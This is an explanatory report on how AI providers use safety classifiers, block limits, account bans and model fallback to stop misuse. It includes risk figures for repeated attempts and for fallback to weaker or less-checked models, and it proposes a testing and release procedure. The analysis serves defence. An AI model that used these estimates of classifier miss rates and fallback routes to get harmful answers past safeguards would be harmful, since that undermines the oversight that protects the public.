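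Anthropic counts refused requests toward its rate limits and charges for some of them. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal that comes before any output is free for cyber requests, but Anthropic charges for it when the request involves biology, developing competing models, or trying to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because they have few false positives, and says it charges for them "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The charge is small for a search like the one in the example. At Claude Opus 5's list price of $5 per million input tokens, 1,000 refusals of a 400-token request cost $2.

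### Innocent users who reach the limit

A permanent three-block limit would close most heavily used accounts because of false flags. Cunningham and colleagues' final design flagged 0.05% of production requests. Some of those were probably harmful, so the rate of false flags is at most 0.05%. At that rate, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 1.4% chance of at least three blocks, and a user who sends 10,000 has an 88% chance. At the older rate of 0.38%, 1,000 requests would give a 73% chance.

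If blocks expire instead, the 5.9% bound no longer holds. A user who stops after two blocks each month and waits for the count to reset has a 38% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within a year.

False flags also fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. If a classifier flags 1% of a biologist's harmless requests, the biologist reaches the third block after about 300 requests, just like the attacker in the example. Block counts can't distinguish the two, so a person has to read the flagged text before the service bans anyone. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that blocked users try again with a narrower request if the task is allowed. This advice can make the problem worse, because each failed retry could add to a simple count of blocks.

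Companies that serve many people through one API account have a similar problem. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million requests a month produce 500 blocks. OpenAI lets these companies send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization. It asks developers to keep blocked people from opening new accounts, and says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends assigning user IDs, requiring sign-up, and warning, slowing down or suspending repeat offenders.

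OpenAI and Anthropic both act in stages. When an organization repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it ends the organization's access to the model, usually after seven days. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says legitimate security work may sometimes trigger the company's safeguards, and describes human review and warnings before the company restricts a single identified user. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account and lets banned users appeal.

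Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000, or about one in nine, succeeded. These figures don't show what share of bans were mistaken, because the ban total covers every reason for a ban and many innocent users may not have appealed.

### Anthropic's refusal signal and fallback

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal. When a safety classifier refuses, the response has the stop reason "refusal". A request that fails an input or copyright check returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text with no special signal.

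The optional fallback re-runs a request on another model, but only if a classifier refused it. It is meant for harmless requests that a classifier wrongly declined. The developer can let Anthropic choose the model based on the refusal's category, or name up to three models from a permitted list. Anthropic recommends no fallback for some categories, and in the default mode those refusals stand.

Anthropic says it sets safeguards separately for each model and policy category, according to the model's capability. A request it blocks on a strong model may therefore be acceptable on a weaker one, whose help would be less dangerous. Safeguards still apply when a blocked request falls back to a second model. That model can also refuse, in which case the developer receives the last refusal.

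Anthropic doesn't document which classifiers check the second model's answer, how strict they are or how often they miss harm. For example, requests refused on Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity reasons can fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's fallback guide doesn't list Opus 4.8 among the models with safety classifiers, but its streaming guide says that classifiers can stop answers on all models since Claude 4. Anthropic earlier advised retrying blocked Sonnet 4.5 requests on Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures". It also doesn't publish each model's default routing or explain whether a refusal counts toward an account warning if the fallback model then answers.

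These details can change the risk considerably. Suppose the second model has a query risk of 5% for the request in the example, and the service re-runs the request on it each time the classifier blocks the first model's answer. If nothing checks the second model's answers, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts rises from 18% to 50%. If a classifier that misses 2% of harmful answers checks them, the chance rises only to 19%. If the service doesn't check them but stops at the third block, the bound on the chance of a harmful answer rises from 5.9% to 19%, assuming the service re-runs all three blocked requests. These figures treat all harmful answers alike, although one from a weaker model may be less useful.

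When a classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the fallback model continues from the partial text. This resembles prefill, because the fallback model starts from an opening it didn't write, and that opening led up to the classifier's intervention. A provider should test this case separately from refusals that come before any output.

Fallback can also distort repeated tests. After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. It recognizes the conversation by a hash of its earlier text, so different models may answer repeats of the same request. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, records which model wrote each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

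### A release procedure

The provider starts by listing every setting that users can reach, including those on older models and those available through services that forward requests. Claude Opus 5 has eight combinations of effort and thinking. Streaming and fallback can each be on or off, which raises the total to 32, and schemas and tools add more.

Testing all of these combinations in depth would be too expensive. A small test of each, with several answers to each of a few hundred requests, can identify the worst ones to test with larger samples. These probably combine a control that weakens the refusal with one that reduces reasoning, such as a strict schema at low effort with thinking off.

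The larger test should measure the query risk and the classifier's miss rate separately. To show directly that fewer than 0.02% of attempts get a harmful answer past the classifier, a tester would need about 15,000 attempts in which none does. Measuring the miss rate requires many harmful answers. If the classifier misses 10 out of 500, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%, and the bound for a three-block limit is between about 3% and 11%. The harmful answers should come from the guarded model under the settings being tested, because a less safe model may write answers that are easier to catch.

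The miss rate then determines how many blocks to allow per account. If the provider accepts a 5% chance of a miss per account and the classifier misses 2% of the time, the provider can allow two blocks but not three. Before enforcing the limit, the provider should run the classifier on real traffic without blocking anything and count how many ordinary accounts would reach the limit. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% figure in a month-long trial of this kind.

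After release, the provider tracks successful appeals, the share of answers that come from a fallback model, and the number of blocks for each account and setting. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers keep looking for new attacks after release, and that the provider respond before the estimated risk reaches its limit, restricting access if necessary.

The provider repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, a classifier, a threshold, a default or a parameter. A setting's behavior can change even if its name doesn't, as when Anthropic recalibrated the effort levels for Opus 5. Developers who use default fallback also need to watch for routing changes, because Anthropic can recommend a different model without any change to their code.

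### Evidence for opening or closing a control

A higher temperature mainly affects the query risk, and the bound for a stopped account doesn't depend on that risk. If the query risk rises from 1% to 10%, a user with a three-block limit still has at most a 5.9% chance of succeeding and reaches the limit sooner. Without the limit, the chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts rises from 18% to 86%. A provider that can reliably stop accounts therefore has less reason to restrict temperature than one that serves anonymous users.

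An API control that raises the miss rate is dangerous in both cases. A schema or a strong logit bias, for example, might do this by producing text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the miss rate rose from 2% to 10%, the bound for a three-block limit would rise to 27%.

A provider can reasonably open a control if the miss rate hasn't risen at the most extreme permitted setting, new accounts are hard to get, and customers need more than a narrower version would offer. It could start with vetted customers and compare their block rates with and without the control. It should close the control if misses rise and retraining the classifier doesn't bring them down, or if human reviewers confirm that misuse is concentrated among accounts that use it. If even one harmful answer would be unacceptable, the provider needs a better classifier before opening the control to the public,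 because stopping an account at its first block still leaves a 2% chance of such an answer.
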